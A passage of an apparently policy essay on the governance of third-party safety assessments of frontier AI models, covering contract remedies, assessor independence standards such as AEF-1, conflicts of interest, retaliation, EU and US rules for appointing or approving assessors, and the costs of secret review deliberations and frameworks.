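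The default does not suit every consequence of a review. An appeal can safely delay payment of a fine, because the delay endangers nobody and the developer can guarantee payment. Publishing a disputed accusation is harder to undo, so a pause of a few days is justified for an arbitrator to check a specific fact. A longer pause would let the developer hold back a timely warning, and no pause is justified when users need the warning to protect themselves.

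### Reviews that rest only on a contract

In most reviews of 2026, none of these public remedies was available. When METR or Apollo Research criticises a developer under a contract, there is no official decision for a court to annul. The Aga Khan faced a similar difficulty after his filly Aliysa won the Oaks, a famous English race, in 1989. She failed a drug test, the Jockey Club disqualified her, and he challenged the decision. The Court of Appeal refused to review it as it would review a public body's, because the club's power over him came from an agreement, so he had only the rights that the agreement gave him.

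A developer's rights against an assessor come mostly from their contract. If the contract promises ten working days for comments and the assessor publishes after four, the developer can sue for damages. If it learns of the plan in time, it can ask a court to delay publication until the ten days are over. It may also sue for defamation over a false statement of fact. But judges will rarely decide whether a risk is "unacceptable", and suing a small nonprofit over a safety warning may harm the developer more than the warning did.

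The parties can avoid most such lawsuits by writing simpler remedies into the contract:

1. The developer has ten working days to correct facts, and the assessor gives a reason for each correction that it rejects.
2. The assessor publishes the developer's reply with the report, up to an agreed length.
3. If a result would seriously affect a release, a second assessor repeats the disputed test from the first assessor's records.
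4. An arbitrator decides disputes about the contract but cannot rewrite the conclusions.

The third remedy depends on records that let a second assessor repeat the work. If the first assessor has kept only its final score, the developer would have to either accept that score or ask for a whole new review. The second assessor should also report to both sides and publish its result even if it confirms the finding. Otherwise the developer could keep commissioning new tests until one gave a favorable result.

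A contract can also provide for a hold, under which the developer promises not to release a model until the assessor, or a review board on appeal, is satisfied. But if the developer breaks that promise, the assessor is unlikely to get a court order before the launch and would have trouble proving its own loss. The public, which would bear the risk, is not a party to the contract and normally cannot enforce it. The assessor's most useful remedy would then be to tell people that the developer had ignored the hold, so the contract must not let the developer block that statement.

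## The rights of third-party assessors

An assessor that accuses a developer of ignoring a safety hold may soon have to defend its own work to a regulator, if the developer complains that the assessor is biased or careless. It may also have to defend itself to a client that wants to end the contract, or to an accrediting body that decides who may do such assessments.

| | When the assessor judges | When someone judges the assessor |
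|---|---|---|
| The other side | The developer | A client, a regulator or an accrediting body |
| What the assessor needs | Control of its findings, enough access, protection from retaliation | Notice of the complaint, the evidence for it, a chance to reply, an impartial decision |
| Who benefits most | Readers of the report | The assessor, and anyone relying on its past reports |

Either side can exploit confusion between the two positions. An assessor may call every complaint an attack on its independence, although independence does not exempt its work from being checked. A developer may use the assessor's duty to answer for its mistakes as a reason to edit the assessor's report.

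### What the open letter demands

The letter that more than 200 researchers signed in September 2026 deals almost entirely with the assessor as judge. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets out five conditions for a credible embedded assessment:

1. **Independence.** Assessors keep full editorial control and disclose and reduce conflicts of interest. No frontier AI company owns or governs them or does other significant business with them, and no payment depends on their findings.
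2. **Several viewpoints.** Each company admits more than one assessor organisation, and assessors may explain where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff.
3. **Transparency.** Assessors publish their methods, findings, evidence, access and terms. They can speak to the company's board promptly and without a filter. The company may redact only within a time limit, and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security or public safety.
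4. **No retaliation.** Companies do not punish an assessor for reasonable methods or unflattering conclusions. Assessors have reasonable protection against retaliatory lawsuits and can count on their funding even after a bad report.
5. **Access.** Assessors see and use what senior employees doing similar risk work can, and talk to relevant staff one to one. Sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties is excepted.

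The first condition would probably rule out Faculty, Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator, if it covers Anthropic's business with Faculty's parent, Accenture. The letter does not specify whether it does, so a company could comply only on paper by routing its business through the evaluator's parent.

OpenAI's November agreements fall short of the fifth condition. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo Research on grounds of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property, and Transluce may use only the models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved. OpenAI also acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than the one METR proposed in October.

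A developer will sometimes have a good reason to refuse access, so assessors need to know the reason. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes that assessors get any further information they request unless the developer has a specific reason to refuse and shares it with them. Explaining a refusal would take the developer very little effort. It would also let an assessor report, for example, that OpenAI had refused four of eleven requests, three of them for security reasons, and that the fourth refusal left a question unanswered.

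The letter contains no procedure for complaints against assessors. The omission is understandable in a public appeal to powerful companies, and the signatories acknowledged that their list was not comprehensive. But a developer that gives outsiders access to its most valuable systems will want to know who would deal with a leak or an incompetent test. If assessors have no procedure to offer, the developer will write its own into the contract.

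### The AEF-1 standard

The letter gives AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, as an example of terms that could become standard. According to Transluce's *Governance*, the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of assessors that Transluce founded and chairs, published AEF-1 on 4 December 2025. AEF-1 includes a checklist that assessors can fill in and publish.

SecureBio, which helped to write AEF-1, has explained how it applies the standard to every assessment:

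- **Access.** It asks for the model as customers will get it, and for a version without safety filters or safety training. If its access was inadequate, it says so in the public report.
- **Conflicts of interest.** It accepts money from some companies to cover costs, but never on terms that depend on the results. No developer may control it organisationally or financially.
- **Autonomy.** It chooses the methods and controls the analysis and wording of its own public reports.
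- **Transparency.** It publishes the results, the settings and the time it had with the model.
- **Sensitive information.** Developers can point out confidential business information for redaction but have no authority to hide unfavourable results. SecureBio states whether any redactions materially affect its conclusions.

These principles are hard to reconcile with Anthropic's right to approve what SecureBio publishes about its models. AEF-1 is a standard for assessors and cannot bind a developer that has not signed it. An assessor can refuse a contract that conflicts with AEF-1, or accept the contract and tell readers exactly where it departs from the standard.

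Readers also have trouble checking whether an assessor has followed AEF-1. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) applied the standard to real evaluation projects, but had to judge access and independence from outward signs because the contract terms were secret. Having assessors disclose the terms of an evaluation, as the letter demands, would solve most of this problem.

Joe Bak-Coleman, a critic of the forum, argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) that AEF-1 is also too weak on conflicts of interest. He points out that a question on its checklist is whether evaluation staff "simultaneously" work for the developer or its direct competitors. Someone who left the developer last month or has a job offer from it can truthfully answer no. One evaluator on METR's November assessment of Anthropic had been in talks with the company about a job, and METR still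 recorded "No". By contrast, the scientific journal *PNAS* treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

METR itself disclosed the job talks, and Bak-Coleman links to those disclosures. AEF-1 also requires assessors to clearly disclose potential conflicts, which should cover a job offer, but a rule this general lets the person with the conflict decide what counts as one. A checklist question about job talks and work in the past two years would take a minute to answer and leave much less room for self-deception.

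Bak-Coleman's other main example concerns competitors. AEF-1 bars the developer under review from controlling the assessor but does not expressly bar a competitor from doing so. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now assessing OpenAI. If Anthropic still owns the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it. Bak-Coleman notes that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, so the investment is a reason for disclosure but not yet for disqualification. He also describes a rule for American heart-disease guidelines, under which an expert with ties to a competing company may join the discussion but may not vote on the affected recommendations. An assessor could adapt this rule by letting a conflicted specialist run tests but not interpret the results.

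The forum is less well placed to enforce such rules. Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) argues that the forum's twelve members share donors, former colleagues and ties to the AI industry. One METR board member, for instance, was also a founding adviser to Transluce. This does not show that anyone has softened a report. However, if members judged complaints about each other, the forum would be close to judging its own case, so it should leave those complaints to outsiders.

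### Why developers want to vet assessors

Developers have their own reasons for restricting which assessors they admit and where those assessors work next. An assessor who works in the office for months will see things by accident, such as a diagram on a whiteboard or a message on a shared screen. Charnock and colleagues accept that on-site work therefore puts intellectual property at greater risk than remote testing does, although physical security can be stronger on site. Their remedies include vetting, supervision, keeping assessors away from unrelated work, and a cooling-off period before an assessor joins a developer it has examined or one of that developer's competitors.

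The cooling-off period slows the movement of secrets to a rival and makes an assessor less tempted to please a future employer. American law imposes a one-year wait on some senior bank examiners, and on some auditors who want top finance jobs at a client. A year is a long time in AI, and the rule would discourage some good applicants from becoming assessors. It still seems reasonable for people who saw training methods or wrote conclusions, especially if the assessor organisation or a common fund compensates them.

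In October, Reuters reported that a bar on assessors working at two developers at once was under discussion. This makes sense for individuals but would do great harm if it covered whole organisations. By the end of November, METR had agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and a bar on the organisation would have forced it to abandon one. Because there are so few qualified assessors, a developer could also use the bar to keep a rigorous one away from its rivals, or keep it occupied with minor work. METR can instead assign different people to each company and keep the companies' files separate, as law firms do with competing clients.

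A complete ban on assessors with past ties to developers would be a mistake. Charnock and colleagues call it impractical and undesirable because so few people have the expertise. Former employees often know a company's weak points. They should disclose their ties, and someone without ties should check their conclusions.

### Retaliation

The crudest forms of retaliation are lawsuits and blocked accounts. In March 2024, researchers who test public models without a contract raised the problem in an open letter calling for a "safe harbor". 01net's *Lettera aperta per la ricerca e valutazione indipendente dell’AI* reports that the terms of service of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others often prohibited research into their models' weaknesses. Companies could close a researcher's account or sue, and often had no formal procedure for the researcher to justify the work or contest the suspension.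 Losing an account can also stop other research that depends on it.

That October, speakers at a workshop of researchers from Stanford, MIT, Princeton and elsewhere again called for legal protection, according to Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024). In an embedded assessment, the parties can put a safe harbour in the contract to protect testing within the agreed scope and reporting through the agreed channels. Charnock and colleagues add that the safe harbour should specify when the protection ends. It would protect an assessor from being sued for trying to break into a monitoring system as agreed, but not for selling the method to a rival.

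A safe harbour cannot stop a developer from quietly retaliating against an assessor by not inviting them back. The developer may have an honest reason, such as wanting different expertise, and the assessor can rarely prove otherwise. Employees who talk to assessors have similar difficulty proving retaliation, as the dismissals at OpenAI showed.

Financial auditing has a partial remedy. An American listed company that dismisses its auditor must announce this within four business days and disclose any important disagreements with the auditor from roughly the past two years. The auditor then writes a public letter stating whether it agrees with the company's account. AI developers could promise to follow the same procedure. A developer could still replace an assessor after a critical report, but the public and the next assessor would learn of the dispute from both sides.

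An assessor's financial independence is harder to protect. An assessor that depends on one developer for a third of its budget will probably have that in mind when it drafts a harsh conclusion, whatever its contract promises. Fixed payments over several years would help. So would a common fund to which all large developers contributed under a formula, with the fund's managers rather than the developers choosing who received the money. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* takes as its model the German TÜV associations, which began by inspecting steam boilers. It draws the lesson that trusted inspection bodies should be built before a disaster makes them necessary.

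### When a developer objects to the Commission's expert

A developer can formally challenge an assessor that the European Commission appoints to examine its model. Article 3 of Regulation 2026/1755 lists factors for the Commission to consider when it checks an assessor's independence from AI providers. These include shared ownership, management, staff or resources, as well as contracts with the developer under review or any other provider over at least the previous 12 months. The assessor must declare its interests and stay independent throughout the appointment.

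This test is wider than AEF-1's ban on control because it expressly covers ties to the developer's rivals. Anthropic's investment in Goodfire would therefore be relevant if the Commission wanted Goodfire to evaluate an OpenAI model. But the same test could count against nearly every experienced assessor. METR, Apollo Research, Transluce, Goodfire and SecureBio all worked with at least one developer in 2026. The Commission must take such contracts into account, but it need not disqualify assessors because of them, and it would have very few experts left if it did.

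Under Article 3(5), the developer may send the Commission reasoned observations that the expert does not meet the legal criteria. Through Article 68 of the AI Act, these criteria cover expertise and careful, objective work as well as independence. Under Article 3(6), the Commission may end the appointment in three situations:

- a material change in circumstances casts serious doubt on the expert's independence;
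- the expert fails to keep confidential information secure;
- the developer's observations "manifestly and unequivocally prove" that the expert does not meet the criteria.

The last standard is rightly very high, because a developer that is doing badly in an evaluation has an obvious motive to attack the evaluator. Even if the developer meets the standard, the Commission may keep the expert, and an objection does not interrupt the evaluation.

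The first of two gaps in Article 3 is that it sets no deadline for objections. A developer could learn in March that an expert once worked for a rival but object only in June, once the results look bad. The UNCITRAL rules, widely used in international arbitration, address this tactic by requiring a party to challenge an arbitrator within 15 days of learning of the appointment or of the reason for doubt. The Commission could ask for objections within a similar period and give late ones less weight.

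The other gap is that Article 3 does not require the Commission to show the expert the developer's objection or hear a reply before ending the appointment. Dismissal for bias or poor security could seriously harm a small research group, since other clients would ask about it for years.

Experts should be entitled to a hearing under general EU law, because the right to be heard in Article 41 of the Charter covers them as well as developers. In *Sopropé* (2008), the Court of Justice held that authorities must respect this right even when the legislation does not mention it. An expert who was denied a hearing would therefore have a good argument, but no quick or certain remedy. In a 2013 case about the detention of migrants, the Court held that a breach leads to annulment only if a hearing could have changed the result. If the appointment rests on a contract, the expert may also have to sue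 under the contract, though EU judges can still apply the Charter when the contract gives them jurisdiction.

A short written procedure would remove most of the doubt. The Commission could send the expert the objection, without the developer's secrets, and allow three working days for an answer. If the objection concerned a leak, the Commission could suspend the expert's access in the meantime. It should also plan for how to treat work already done, because a developer will argue that a biased expert's results are worthless. A second expert could repeat a sample of the tests from the records, so that valid results could still be used if the first expert were removed.

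### Approval of auditors under American laws

The United States has no comparable rules for removing an appointed expert, partly because under its audit laws developers hire their auditors by private contract. Illinois's SB 315 requires a large developer to "annually retain a third party" to audit its compliance, as Charnock and colleagues quote the law. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). From 1 January 2028, developers with annual revenue above $500 million must commission these audits and publish summaries.

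The developer thus hires the auditor, can presumably replace it the following year, and publishes the summary. The auditor therefore most needs the right to publicly correct a summary that misrepresents its audit. Suppose the audit finds that a developer followed its safety framework in nine areas and ignored it in the tenth, and the summary reports "strong compliance across nearly all areas". The summary would be true, but readers would learn nothing about the area that mattered. If the summary leaves out a failure, the contract should let the auditor publish its own list of the developer's failures, without confidential details.

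In 2025, California lawmakers introduced bills that would give the state a larger role. Under an early version of SB 813, the attorney general would designate private bodies for renewable three-year terms to certify AI models. Each body would have to report annually to the attorney general and the legislature. The attorney general could revoke a designation if, for example, the body failed to follow its own plan, lost its independence from the AI industry, or had certified a model that went on to cause significant harm.

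Revoking an assessor's designation because a model it certified later caused serious harm is unfair to a careful assessor. A body that correctly estimates a 1% chance of serious failure in each of 50 models has about a 40% chance of seeing at least one fail. If it could lose its designation for that, it would refuse to certify models that are worth the risk or look for clients with the least ambitious products. Serious harm should start an inquiry into the assessor's work, based on what a competent assessor could have known at the time.

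AB 1405 took a lighter approach, in which AI auditors would enrol with a state agency and the public could report misconduct by an enrolled auditor. Enrolment identifies an auditor but is weak evidence of competence. Auditors also need a right to reply to complaints on their record, because a developer could otherwise fill that record with untested accusations just before another company decided whether to hire them.

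The federal FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is still a bill. Fortune (2026) argues that it would turn independent verification into a profession, with engineers, auditors and eventually insurers. If that happens, assessors will need approval to make a living, and the case for giving them a hearing before they lose approval will be much stronger. American courts already require a fair procedure when a state takes away a licence someone needs for work, but a contractor whom a private client does not rehire has no such constitutional protection.

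### How American regulators inspect audit firms

The most developed system for judging assessors covers the firms that audit listed companies. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The board inspects the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Its inspectors choose some of a firm's audits and check whether the firm had enough evidence for its conclusions. They also examine the firm's quality control, meaning the training, supervision and internal checks meant to prevent bad audits.

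The audit firm has 30 days to respond to a draft report, and the board attaches the response to the final report. The public part of the report describes faults in particular audits, usually without naming the client. The board keeps criticisms of the firm's quality control private for 12 months and publishes them only if the firm has not fixed the problems to the board's satisfaction by then. The firm can ask the Securities and Exchange Commission to review the matter if it disagrees with the final report or with the board's view that it has not fixed a problem.

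The 12 months of privacy give a firm a reason to fix its weaknesses rather than deny them. The board has accepted most firms' fixes, which suggests that the incentive works, although the public has to trust the board's judgement of what counts as a fix.

The board inspected Deloitte in 2007 and finished its report in May 2008. In October 2011 it published the private part because Deloitte had not adequately dealt with some of its criticisms in time. This was the first time it had done so for one of the four largest firms. One criticism was that the firm's culture tolerated auditors doing too little critical analysis of what clients' managers told them. Investors who had relied on Deloitte's audits in the meantime therefore learned of this weakness four years after the inspection.

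Publication seems to hurt audit firms. Albert Nagy found in 2014 that firms lost market share after the board published criticisms of their quality control. It is less clear that publicity improves audits. Jeff Boone, Inder Khurana and K. K. Raman studied a separate public penalty that the board imposed on Deloitte in December 2007 over a single audit. Deloitte then did worse than its main competitors at keeping and winning clients, but the researchers found no improvement in its audit quality relative to theirs. Fear of publication may still have improved quality at every firm, which a comparison between firms would not show.

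AI assessors could use the same steps with shorter periods and fewer secrets.

| Step | Audit firms | A version for AI assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Reply to the draft | 30 days, attached to the final report | Ten working days, attached to the final report |
| A fault in one review | Public, usually without the client's name | Public, with the name of the report, so that readers can stop relying on it |
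| Weak quality control | Private for 12 months | Private for three months, unless it affects a review in progress |
| Further review | The securities regulator | A body without assessors or developers among its members |

Twelve months of confidentiality would be too long because a developer may release several models in that time. No confidentiality at all would also be unwise. Many assessors are small nonprofits, and a harsh report about a problem they could have fixed in a week might put one out of business, leaving developers with fewer critics.

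### Should a complaint suspend an assessor?

A developer that fears a bad result will be tempted to complain about the assessor during the review. If every complaint suspended the assessor, this tactic would often work. If a neutral person took ten working days to decide each complaint, three unfounded complaints in a row would suspend the assessor for 30 of the 80 working days in an embedded review. A single complaint would use up all the time available for a five-day test before a model's release.

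But some complaints are urgent. If a member of the team is copying a training method, ten more days of access could do damage that no later decision can undo. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a leak would cost the developer €40 million, while a wrongful ten-day suspension would cost €1 million in lost testing for one person and €6 million for the whole team. If q is the chance that the complaint is true, suspension is worth its cost when q × €40 million exceeds (1 − q) × the cost of a wrongful suspension. Suspending one person is therefore worth it if the complaint has more than about a 2.4% chance of being true, and suspending the whole team if the chance is more than about 13%.

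This is a strong argument for acting quickly against an individual and slowly against an organisation. But the calculation depends on the value of the secret, and the developer would supply that figure. The neutral person should therefore ask for some evidence, such as an access log, before suspending anyone for longer than a day.

The U.S. Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in *Barry v. Barchi* in 1979. New York's racing authorities had suspended John Barchi, a harness-horse trainer, for 15 days after one of his horses tested positive for a drug. The Court accepted that the state could suspend him before a full hearing, since it had a test result and good reason to act fast. But the state had to give him a prompt hearing afterwards, and New York's law allowed so much delay that a trainer could serve the whole suspension before anyone decided whether he deserved it. An assessor suspended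 from a short review could likewise miss the rest of it before getting a hearing.

The right response therefore depends on the kind of complaint.

| The developer alleges that | During the review |
|---|---|
| A team member is leaking secrets | That person's access stops the same day if there is some evidence, and a neutral person hears them within two working days |
| A team member is negotiating a job with a rival | That person may explain past tests but does not draft conclusions until the complaint is decided |
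| The assessor organisation has a hidden financial tie | The review continues, the report discloses the dispute, and another organisation checks the main results |
| The tests are badly designed | The review continues, and the developer answers the draft |

Complaints about test design are the easiest to abuse, because any test of an advanced model can be criticized. The developer can already challenge a test by commenting on the draft, publishing a reply or asking a second assessor to repeat it.

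Whenever a complaint interrupts a review, the review should be extended by the number of days lost. If the developer has promised not to release the model until the review is over, this would delay the release by the same number of days. A developer would then gain nothing by complaining just to use up the assessor's time, but would accept the delay if it feared for its secrets.

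## When secret deliberations weaken accountability

Before suspending an assessor, a neutral person will probably question both sides, write a draft and perhaps change their mind. An assessor does much the same before calling a model dangerous, and so does a government office before delaying a release. Outsiders seldom see these deliberations. How much that matters depends on what else they can find out about the decision.

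Mark Bovens defined accountability in 2007 as a relationship between someone who acts and a forum that judges the action. In a safety review, this requires the reviewing body to explain its judgement to others who can question it and impose a consequence. A court might annul the decision, or clients might stop hiring the assessor. If the people who receive the explanation cannot impose a consequence, the body has informed them but is not accountable to them. Hatheway (2026) applied the same idea to developers in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, arguing that a government review of a model is not meaningful oversight if it can have no consequences.

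A reviewing body can be accountable to one group but not another. METR gave Anthropic a full report in November 2026 and the public a heavily redacted one, so Anthropic could question METR's reasoning much more closely than the public could.

### What a reviewing body can keep secret

Suppose five experts vote three to two to let a developer release a model only to existing customers. They could keep any of the following secret.

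| What can be secret | In this example | What outsiders lose |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts | An early version recommended a three-month delay | Signs that someone softened the conclusion |
| Who said what | A named expert doubted the developer's test logs | The chance to see whether a person with a conflict of interest steered the result |
| Votes | Three to two | How close the decision was |
| Dissents | Two experts thought the safeguard would fail against groups of agents | The best argument against the decision |
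| Reasons | The safeguard stopped 96% of attacks | The chance to find a mistake |
| The standard applied | 95% is enough | The chance to check that the body treats developers alike |
| The decision | Release to existing customers only | Any knowledge that the experts made a judgement |

A panel's vote count can help readers judge how likely its decision is to be wrong. Suppose each of five experts is right 80% of the time, their errors are independent, and the model was equally likely to be safe or unsafe before they looked. A unanimous panel has about a 0.1% chance of being wrong, and a panel split three to two has a 20% chance. The announcement "the panel approved the model" would be the same in both cases. Real experts read the same evidence and share some blind spots, so a unanimous vote is weaker evidence than this calculation suggests, but readers would still want to know the split.

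### The argument from candour

The usual argument for secrecy is that frank discussion improves judgement, that reviewers speak less frankly if outsiders will learn what they said, and that only secrecy can secure frankness. Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the US Federal Reserve, told a committee of Congress in 1993 that members of the Fed's interest-rate committee needed to test half-formed ideas on each other. He feared that publicity would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". A safety reviewer might similarly hesitate to ask whether a developer had faked its logs if the question could appear in a newspaper.

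Greenspan's prediction was soon tested. Staff had recorded the committee's meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed the tapes were then erased. In October 1993, most members learned that typed transcripts had survived. Under pressure from Congress, the Fed quickly agreed to publish the old transcripts with a five-year delay, and members could expect the same for future ones. *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) compares what members said before and after they knew the public would eventually read it.

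The researchers used the transcripts of 149 meetings between 1987 and 2006, which contain about 5.5 million words. An algorithm sorted the vocabulary into topics and estimated how much of each statement dealt with each topic. The researchers analysed the discussion of the economy separately from the discussion of interest rates. In the first, members mostly presented views they had prepared over several weeks. The second was more spontaneous, and Greenspan opened it by stating the policy he preferred.

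After 1993 the meetings became less interactive, more scripted and more focused on numbers. But the economy also changed during those years, which could have altered the discussion by itself. The researchers therefore compared newer members with experienced ones, since newcomers have more of a reputation to build and should react more strongly to publicity. If newcomers' use of dissenting language fell by five points and veterans' by two, the researchers would attribute the extra three points to the newcomers' greater concern for their reputations.

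Publicity had both good and bad effects on newcomers. When discussing the economy, they used more numbers and covered a wider range of topics than before, relative to their colleagues, which suggests that they prepared more. But when discussing interest rates, they spoke up less often, covered fewer topics and used less dissenting language, which suggests they were trying to fit in.

To compare these effects, Hansen and colleagues measured how much a member's choice of topics influenced what others, especially Greenspan, discussed. Newcomers became more influential after 1993. The researchers concluded that the benefit of better preparation was at least as important as the harm from conformity.

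The study is good evidence that people speak less freely when they expect exposure, at least when they are new and the discussion is spontaneous. It gives much less support to the claim that exposure makes judgements worse, because it did not measure whether the committee set better interest rates. A newcomer who influenced Greenspan with impressive figures could have persuaded him of something false.

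Members may also have moved some frank discussion elsewhere. Greenspan used to visit other governors before meetings to explain his views, and no transcript covers those conversations. The researchers doubt that this explains their results, because the effects were stronger among the regional bank presidents, who worked in other cities and had fewer chances to visit the chairman.

Exposure could do more harm in AI safety than at the Fed, whose members did not depend on the subject of their discussions for access or future jobs. The Fed also waited five years to publish its discussions, which softened the effect. Publishing a safety panel's discussions the next morning would be much harsher.

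### Would hiding names be enough?

According to the study, the change occurred because members cared what outsiders thought of their individual expertise. If so, a reviewing body could publish the arguments without saying who made them. The Bank of England long did roughly this, publishing minutes that summarised the discussion of interest rates without attributing arguments, but that listed each member's vote. Judges on many courts go further by publishing signed dissents after conferring in private, yet they still seem to discuss cases frankly.

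If a panel has only one virologist, readers will guess who made the argument about viruses even when names are hidden. A developer's lawyers could also quote an anonymous doubt to attack the panel's finding, so reviewers might avoid voicing doubts even if nobody could trace the doubts to them. These are fair reasons to keep drafts and raw conversations private for a time, in addition to hiding names.

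The need to protect half-formed ideas can justify keeping deliberations secret, but it does not justify hiding the standard, the reasons or the decision. A reviewing body should have its standard before deliberations begin, and its reasons should describe what it concluded, not what someone suggested along the way. American public records law makes a similar distinction. In *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed a federal agency to withhold advice that came before a decision, but not memoranda that explained a final decision to drop a case.

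### What secrecy can hide

If a reviewing body withholds its standard and its reasons, outsiders cannot detect errors or favouritism, and the developer under review does not know what to appeal against. Suppose the body tests three models with dangerous requests and usually orders a hold if a model answers more than 10% of them.

| Developer | Requests answered | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8% | Release |
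| B | 12% | Hold |
| C | 13% | Release |

If the body publishes the limit and the scores along with its decisions, anyone can see that it made an exception for C's model and ask why. The reason may be good, such as that C sells only to a few laboratories with strict controls, or it may be improper, such as a call from C's chief executive to a minister. Developer B can also argue that it deserves the same treatment as C, or show that its own score should have been 9%. If B saw only the decisions, it would not know whether to dispute the score, the limit or the exception.

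Written reasons are less useful for detecting pressure. An official who gives in to a minister can still write a respectable explanation about C's customers, and readers will find nothing wrong with it. The evidence of pressure would be in the drafts and messages, which are the records a reviewing body has the best case for keeping private.

Defenders of secrecy can reply that an overseer should read this material for everyone else. An inspector or a legislative committee could see the draft that recommended holding C's model, find the telephone call made the next morning, and ask the official about it. This is a good reply, but only if the overseer has:

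- all the drafts, votes and messages, including those held by contractors;
- the right to question reviewers separately, without their managers present;
- staff who can understand the tests and repeat some of them;
- a budget and appointment that neither the reviewing body nor a developer controls;
- the power to reopen a decision, or at least to publish a warning about it.

A right to see records is of little use if nobody has kept them. In November 2026 a federal judge ordered the Pentagon to preserve emails, text messages, drafts and notes from Project Meridian, an advisory panel on military technology whose leaders include Elon Musk. According to IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'*, she called its work "entirely opaque and closed to the public" and noted that the court did not know how long the contractor running the panel kept its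 documents. The panel does not review AI models, but the same problem could arise with a private assessor working for a government. The assessor's contract should specify how long it must keep drafts.

Even a good overseer only partly restores accountability. If it announces that it found nothing improper, the public has to trust a second judgement made in secret. Developer B still cannot argue its own case, and the overseer may not think of the arguments that B's engineers would make. An overseer therefore works best alongside published reasons, and should replace them only where publication would be dangerous.

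### The unpublished American framework

In the American government's voluntary reviews of new AI models, even the standard is secret. President Trump ordered the scheme on 2 June 2026. TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* explains that three agencies were to decide which models the scheme covered. Under the order, developers of those models could choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before release. The order prohibits officials from making the scheme a mandatory licence. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that the administration had completed the framework but would not describe its contents.

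On 4 August, officials explained the framework to invited companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that officials would share the details only with participants. Semafor reported that officials also planned a public event to promote the framework, and that the White House did not answer its question about why the text was secret.

This secrecy puts companies outside the meeting at a disadvantage. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) describes a letter in which more than 25 organisations from left and right asked the White House to publish the framework's text, and notes that officials had generally left out smaller and open-source developers. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the documents on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), an account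 of the case, describes the framework as covering certain models whose code is not public. That might explain why open-source developers were left out, but it would not explain leaving out a small company with a closed model. Such a company cannot decide sensibly whether to volunteer for a review whose rules it has not read.

Secrecy also makes it impossible for outsiders to establish whether the reviews are voluntary in practice. Allen argues that the executive branch is now choosing which companies may release their products. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, told Semafor that the scheme was a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". The June order lets a company release its model without a review, so both critics are wrong if officials are following it. But companies may still find a formally voluntary review hard to refuse, and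 only those that have read the framework can tell how much pressure it puts on them.

CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished. The lawsuit then produced a list of documents but not the documents. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* described this as a refusal despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) gives the most detailed account, though it comes from a small website. It reports that on 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cybersecurity policy at the White House, withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total.

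| Record | What the public now knows | Grounds for withholding it |
|---|---|---|
| The framework | Its title, its date of 31 July and its length of seven pages | National security, a law on sharing cybersecurity information, and protection of internal or presidential discussions |
| A draft executive order from May, which officials cite as the record on legal authority | That it includes a discussion with government lawyers | Protection of internal or presidential discussions |
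| 28 messages to AI companies | That they name "trusted partners" allowed to use a model before release | National security, the same cybersecurity law and commercial confidentiality |

Some of these grounds may well be sound. The agencies' testing process is classified, according to the Brennan Center, a legal research institute. A list of the weaknesses that testers look for could help an attacker. The protection of internal discussions is a weaker ground for withholding a finished framework. However, it also covers some communications with the president, and the Supreme Court's reasoning about final decisions may not apply to those.

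The least convincing claim is that officials could not safely release any of the text. An attacker would gain little from rules about who makes the final decision, how long a review takes and whether a developer may answer a bad result. If the seven pages contain no such rules, the public should know that too. The judge can read the pages in private and decide, which is the kind of oversight that defenders of secrecy recommend. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling by early November.

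The White House has since been more open about a different arrangement, its voluntary accord with six companies. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported in December that each company is to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and aims to have an independent board committee review its compliance by 31 January 2027. Outsiders can use these dates to check whether companies keep their promises, but not to learn how the government judges a model.

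Another part of the government's policy became public only through the press. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to give their newest models to British government testers until American officials had tested them. A senior official told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". There may be good security reasons for this order of testing. But delaying another country's safety tests also affects people there, and keeping the policy secret prevents them and others from challenging it.

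### METR's review of the gpt-oss tests

OpenAI kept a standard secret in a different way when it released gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download, in August 2025. It first had to decide whether a malicious person could retrain the model to reach a "High" level of dangerous capability under OpenAI's own safety policy. In effect, OpenAI reviewed its own model. It retrained the model this way itself, tested the result, and asked METR and others to criticise its methods.

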